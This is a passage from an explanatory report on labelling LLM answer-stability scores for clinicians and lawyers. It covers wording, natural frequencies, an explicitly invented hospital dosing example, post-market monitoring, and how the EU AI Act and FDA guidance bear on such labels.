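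A model can also give the same answer every time when speakers disagree about what a text means. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* points out that asking a model for the ordinary meaning assumes that there is one correct answer. If there isn't one, that can decide an insurance case, because US courts often interpret ambiguous policies in favour of the policyholder. Suppose 55% of speakers think a policy excludes a claim and 45% think it covers it. A model that answers "excluded" ten times out of ten has matched the majority. But a judge who took the low entropy of those answers as proof that the policy is clear might rule for the insurer, when the ambiguity should have favoured the policyholder.

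## How deployers should describe the score to users

Doctors and lawyers are less likely to misread a score if the deployer, the organisation that puts the system into use, describes it well on the screen.

Suppose a hospital's system answers a question about a drug dose and shows a green badge reading "98% confident". The 98% comes from asking one model the question 50 times and getting the same dose 49 times. A doctor who takes the badge literally will expect about two wrong doses in every 100. But when the hospital's pharmacists graded 200 answers with agreement this high, they found 10 wrong, or five in every 100. The hospital is invented, and its figures reuse the counts from the earlier calibration example.

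### What to call the number

"Answer stability" is a better label for an agreement rate than "confidence" because it describes what the software measured. "Confidence" suggests a probability of being right, which an agreement rate isn't. Scores that aren't based on agreement need other names.

| Source of the number | Name | Wording for a label |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers | Answer stability | "Same dose in 49 of 50 tries" |
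| Token probabilities | Wording probability | "The model gave this wording a high probability" |
| The model's own statement | Model's self-rating | "The model rated its own answer 98 out of 100" |
| Graded answers | Checked accuracy | "190 of 200 similar answers were right" |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has started to treat stability and calibration separately. Its discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026) proposes testing ten abilities, according to a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). One is reproducibility, tested with repeated runs and paraphrased questions. Another is calibration, where false confidence about outdated information counts as a safety failure. A model that gave the same outdated dose every time could pass the reproducibility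 test and fail the calibration test. An FDA advisory committee similarly recommended that developers report error and hallucination rates as well as repeatability.

"Confidence" has the advantage of being a word users already know. A hospital can also convert the score into a real probability by grading answers, but it can then state that result directly. "Stability" has a drawback in a hospital, where a "stable" patient is one in no immediate danger. The label should therefore always include the count, such as "49 of 50 tries", so that users don't have to rely on the name alone to understand the score.

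A deployer can test the wording by showing the label to a few dozen users and asking how many of 100 answers with that label they would expect to be wrong. If most guess two but the pharmacists found five, the label needs rewriting.

### Counts, percentages and words

Many risk communication researchers recommend natural frequencies, which are counts of cases such as "10 of 200". The best-known evidence concerns medical tests. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues reported in 2007 that they gave 160 gynaecologists the accuracy of mammograms in percentages and asked how likely a woman with a positive result was to have cancer. 21% chose the right answer, and 87% did after a training session on turning the percentages into counts of women.

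If a supplier reports that "90% of right answers and 40% of wrong answers get a low uncertainty score," readers have to apply Bayes' rule to work out how often an answer with a low score is wrong. They can read the error rate directly from "Of 800 answers with a low score, 80 were wrong."

Counts have less of an advantage for a single risk. In a 2011 trial with nearly 3,000 US adults, Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz found that people understood the benefits and harms of drugs slightly better from percentages than from counts per 1,000. A label can give both, as in "10 of 200 (5%)". The count also shows how many answers the percentage is based on. One error in 20 answers is also 5%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%, compared with 2.4% to 9.0% for 10 in 200.

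Words such as "likely" are hard to interpret. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) compared how 19 language models and people in 20 earlier studies translated 11 probability words into numbers. People put "possible" at about 37 out of 100 on average, but their answers cluster near zero and near 50, so few individuals seem to mean 37. A label reading "error possible" could suggest almost no risk to one doctor and an even chance to another. People's average values for "likely" and "unlikely" also added up to only 85, so a reader can't work out one by subtracting the other from 100.

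The models ranked the words in the same order as people did, but generally gave them higher values. "Possible" averaged about 51. If a model writes "possible" for a risk of one in two, a reader who takes it to mean "almost never" will badly underestimate the risk.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gives deployers a reason not to let a language model turn the score into words. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, were given 100 simulated predictions from another system, covering ten levels of probability and ten of certainty. For each prediction, they chose one phrase for its likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for its uncertainty. The models usually chose the same phrase when asked again, but the order of their phrases often didn't match the order of the numbers, especially for uncertainty. Giving them the exact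 figures instead of raw samples made their choices less sensitive to the subject of the prediction, but didn't solve the problem.

The result for uncertainty may understate the models' ability. Even the least certain predictions had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so a sensible speaker might have called all of them fairly certain, but the scoring penalised models that left some of the phrases unused. Still, a hospital has no reason to risk a model's wording, since ordinary software can insert the counts into a sentence that a person has written and tested.

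The answer's wording matters too, because a reply that begins "The correct dose is definitely" will undercut a careful label. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether telling models to hedge when unsure made their hedges more informative. On the factual questions in SimpleQA, the AUROC of hedging rose from 0.76 to 0.81 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.51 to 0.70 for a large Qwen model. Their calibration errors remained large, at 0.34 and 0.19 respectively. A hospital could reasonably add such an instruction, but it would still need the graded error rate.

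### The badge rewritten

The label beside the dose could read:

> **Answer stability: high.** One model gave this dose in 49 of 50 tries. In a September 2026 check, 10 of 200 answers at this level were wrong (5%). Confirm the dose in the formulary before prescribing.

The label should link to the drug's entry in the formulary, the hospital's list of approved drugs, which usually includes dosing advice. The instructions for use can contain a longer note.

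| Subject | Text of the note |
|---|---|
| What the software repeated | The software sent the same question, patient details and formulary extract to Model M (version of 3 August 2026) 50 times at temperature 1. It counted how many answers gave the same dose, route and interval. |
| Checked error rate | In September 2026 two pharmacists graded a random sample of answers for adults on medical wards, without seeing the stability level. At high stability, 10 of 200 answers were wrong. The true rate is probably between 2% and 9%. Three of the 10 errors could have caused serious harm. |
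| Patients outside the check | The sample did not include children, pregnant women, or patients on dialysis or in intensive care. The error rate for them is unknown. |
| What the score cannot detect | The model may give the same wrong dose every time. The formulary extract may be out of date, or the patient's recorded weight or kidney function may be wrong. Fifty matching answers do not rule out any of these. |
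| Period of use | These figures apply until 31 December 2026. They lapse earlier if the model, prompt, settings, formulary or patient group changes. |

The short label includes "one model" because users could otherwise read "49 of 50" as 49 separate opinions. It no longer includes the percentage of matching answers, partly because that percentage was only a rough estimate. A model that gave this dose only 89% of the time could still plausibly produce 49 matches in 50.

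The number of graded cases means little to users who don't know the setting the cases came from. In its guidance on decision support, discussed below, the FDA describes software for follow-up after mammograms. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and gave doctors a summary of its performance, but the FDA found this information inadequate. Doctors couldn't tell whether the developer had validated the software on separate data, or how the cases divided by site, breast density and ethnicity, so they couldn't judge whether the results would hold for their own patients.

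The note counts serious errors separately because a tenfold overdose and a harmless rounding difference would otherwise each count as one wrong answer. The advisory committee also listed severity among the things to report.

The new label is grey instead of green, because green suggests the doctor has nothing left to do. The evidence on colour is limited, though, since Qazi and colleagues' traffic-light trial didn't compare colours.

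Most of the detail belongs in the note because more text beside an answer can increase trust for the wrong reason. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Steyvers and others in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers whether or not the answers were accurate.

### What the user should do at each level

| Answer stability | Wrong answers in the check | What the doctor sees | What the doctor does |
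|---|---|---|---|
| High (48 to 50 matching) | 10 of 200, or 5 in 100 | The dose and the label | Confirms the dose in the formulary |
| Medium (35 to 47) | 20 of 100, or 20 in 100 | The dose, marked "unconfirmed" | Works out the dose from the formulary and the patient's record, then compares |
| Low (under 35) | 25 of 50, or 50 in 100 | No dose, and a link to the formulary | Works out the dose, or asks a pharmacist |

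Pharmacists should also fully check a random tenth of the high-stability answers, including against the weight and kidney function in the patient's record. A quick look at the formulary can miss a dose that is right for most adults but wrong for the patient. These checks would also let the hospital discover consistent errors, which the score does not flag.

The hospital could require less checking where mistakes do less harm. If the system only suggested which leaflet to give a patient, a nurse might accept high-stability answers without a lookup and rely on spot checks to catch errors. A law firm has less freedom because it has the same duty to check a filing at every stability level. Its label might read "Same case named in 10 of 10 tries; not checked against court records".

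### Whether to show the score at all

If a doctor has to confirm every dose anyway, a high-stability label saves little time and may lead the doctor to check less carefully. Experts disagree about what to do instead.

*FDA's Human Factors Expectations*, a guide for device manufacturers from the consultancy Emergo by UL, suggests displaying confidence levels and making users check the AI's work when confidence falls below a threshold. The traffic-light trial gives this approach some support, and Tao and colleagues cite experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved people's accuracy. The results of Fregosi and colleagues and of Villavicencio and colleagues were less encouraging. A rule that requires checks only below a threshold also exempts errors the model makes consistently, because the model's confidence in them is high.

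In the invented hospital, hiding the 50 least stable of the 350 graded answers lowers the error rate from 16% (55 wrong) to 10% (30 wrong out of 300), but it also hides 25 right answers. Doctors may also take a missing dose as advice against the drug. The message could say "No dose shown. This is not advice against the drug", but a similar explanation may not have worked for some of the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study. A link to the formulary would at least give the doctor something better to act on. Under the FDA's discussion paper, as Innolitics describes it, too many refusals would also count as a failure.

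A third proposal, which Xu and colleagues' results support, is to ask for the doctor's own answer first. For a dose, the system could ask the doctor to enter one or choose "don't know", and then point out any difference from its own answer. This would be too slow in an emergency, and a busy doctor might type anything to get past the screen. It also wouldn't help a doctor who doesn't know the dose, which is presumably the reason many doctors ask.

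The hospital could keep the score off the screen and use it to decide which answers a pharmacist reviews first. Doctors would then see only the dose, its source and the instruction to confirm it. This looks like the safer default for drug doses, because the score is known to sort answers well but its effect on doctors is uncertain. Showing the score makes more sense where users will skip some checks whatever the hospital says and need to know which ones matter most.

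### Keeping the published figure current

A checked error rate describes one version of a system during one period. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper proposes three ways to monitor a device after it goes on sale. The manufacturer could repeat the original tests against the original thresholds, have independent clinicians review a sample of real answers, and watch for drift, which is a gradual change in inputs or performance.

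A hospital can do the clinical review with the spot checks it already makes. If the system gives 1,000 high-stability answers a month and the hospital checks a tenth of them, it will have 100 graded answers. Suppose it investigates whenever 10 or more of the 100 are wrong. If the error rate is still 5%, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 3% of months, and at least once in 29% of years. If the rate has doubled to 10%, the hospital has a 55% chance of detecting the increase in the first month and a 91% chance within three months. A lower threshold would detect the increase sooner but cause more false alarms.

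Three months is too long to wait after a supplier replaces the model. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of changes, and its author has proposed running a standard set of test questions every night to detect unannounced changes. A hospital could do the same. When the model changes, the label should drop the old error rate and read "Not yet checked on this version" until the pharmacists have graded new answers.

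The nightly test won't reveal that the right answer has changed. So when a new edition of the formulary changes a drug's dose, the hospital has to withdraw the figure for that drug and recheck the answers its pharmacists had marked as right.

### What EU law requires

Three articles of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, are relevant to a label like this one. They apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and they place duties on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or markets it under its own name.

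Article 13 requires instructions for use that state the system's level of accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where applicable, the instructions must also help deployers interpret the output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and also requires the instructions to state it.

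Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to monitor the system, follow its instructions, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that puts its own name on a high-risk system can also take on the provider's duties. The Act covers providers outside the EU if they place their systems on the EU market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

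None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that help courts research and interpret the law.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

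An ordinary law firm's research tool will usually fall outside both groups, because the administration of justice category covers courts and similar bodies. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives delays in preparing technical standards as part of the reason for the change. It also lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where a product's own rules give equal protection, so the duties for medical devices could change again before 2028.

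Deployers of every kind, including law firms, must already take measures to support AI literacy among staff who use these systems. Until July they had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, and White & Case describe the new requirement as softer. Teaching doctors that "49 of 50 tries" does not mean a 98% chance of being right would be an obvious way to comply.

### What the FDA asks of decision support

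US law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device. The FDA explains the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that replaced a 2022 version in January. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics had argued that the 2022 version set conditions with no basis in the statute.

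The last of the exemption's four conditions is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends meeting this condition by telling clinicians what data the software needs, how the developer validated it and what is unknown about the particular patient, such as a missing test result. It also warns against overloading them with information and recommends putting the most relevant facts first. This advice supports a short label with a longer note behind it. For software that warns of drug interactions, the FDA suggests a direct link to a trusted, current source.

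A system that helps doctors choose non-urgent doses from current drug labelling might qualify. Software for urgent decisions doesn't, because the FDA believes automation bias increases when clinicians have no time to weigh other information. Software for patients doesn't qualify either, and one of the FDA's examples of a regulated device calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes.

The guidance also covers software that offers a single recommendation instead of a list. The FDA says it won't enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A developer can't use answer stability to show that only one option is appropriate, because a model may leave out the alternatives every time, as in the earlier metformin example.

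The FDA expects fuller labelling for software that does count as a device. King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* describes a January 2025 draft in which the agency asks for performance data, all known limitations, and metrics or graphics that put the output in context. MedTech Dive reported that the agency was reviewing comments on the draft before issuing a final version.

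### Where the rules leave the meaning open

The AI Act requires providers to declare accuracy, but its articles don't define "confidence" or require an error rate for each level of a score. The provider of the invented dosing system could declare its overall accuracy of 84% in the instructions and still display "98% confident" beside an answer. A regulator might object that the badge doesn't help anyone interpret the output correctly, but the provider could reply that the instructions explain it on a later page.

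The badge's legal status may depend on how the provider describes it. Under the European Union's amendment, an AI component has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, but not if it is meant only to assist users. Two companies could therefore describe the same score differently, one as a safeguard and the other as a convenience. The description matters less when the whole program is a medical device that needs outside assessment, because the program can then be high-risk without a safety component.

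The criteria and examples in the FDA's decision support guidance don't mention confidence or uncertainty scores. A developer could list a score among the things "known" about a patient's case, even though the score describes the model, not the patient. US law prohibits false or misleading labelling on medical devices, but that general rule doesn't settle what "98%" must be a percentage of.

The August discussion paper comes closest to addressing the question, by separating calibration from reproducibility. Its comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and it sets no requirements. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. Until then, a hospital can settle what the score means in its purchase contract, by requiring the supplier to state what each percentage on the screen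 measures, provide the counts used to calculate it, and give notice before changing the model.
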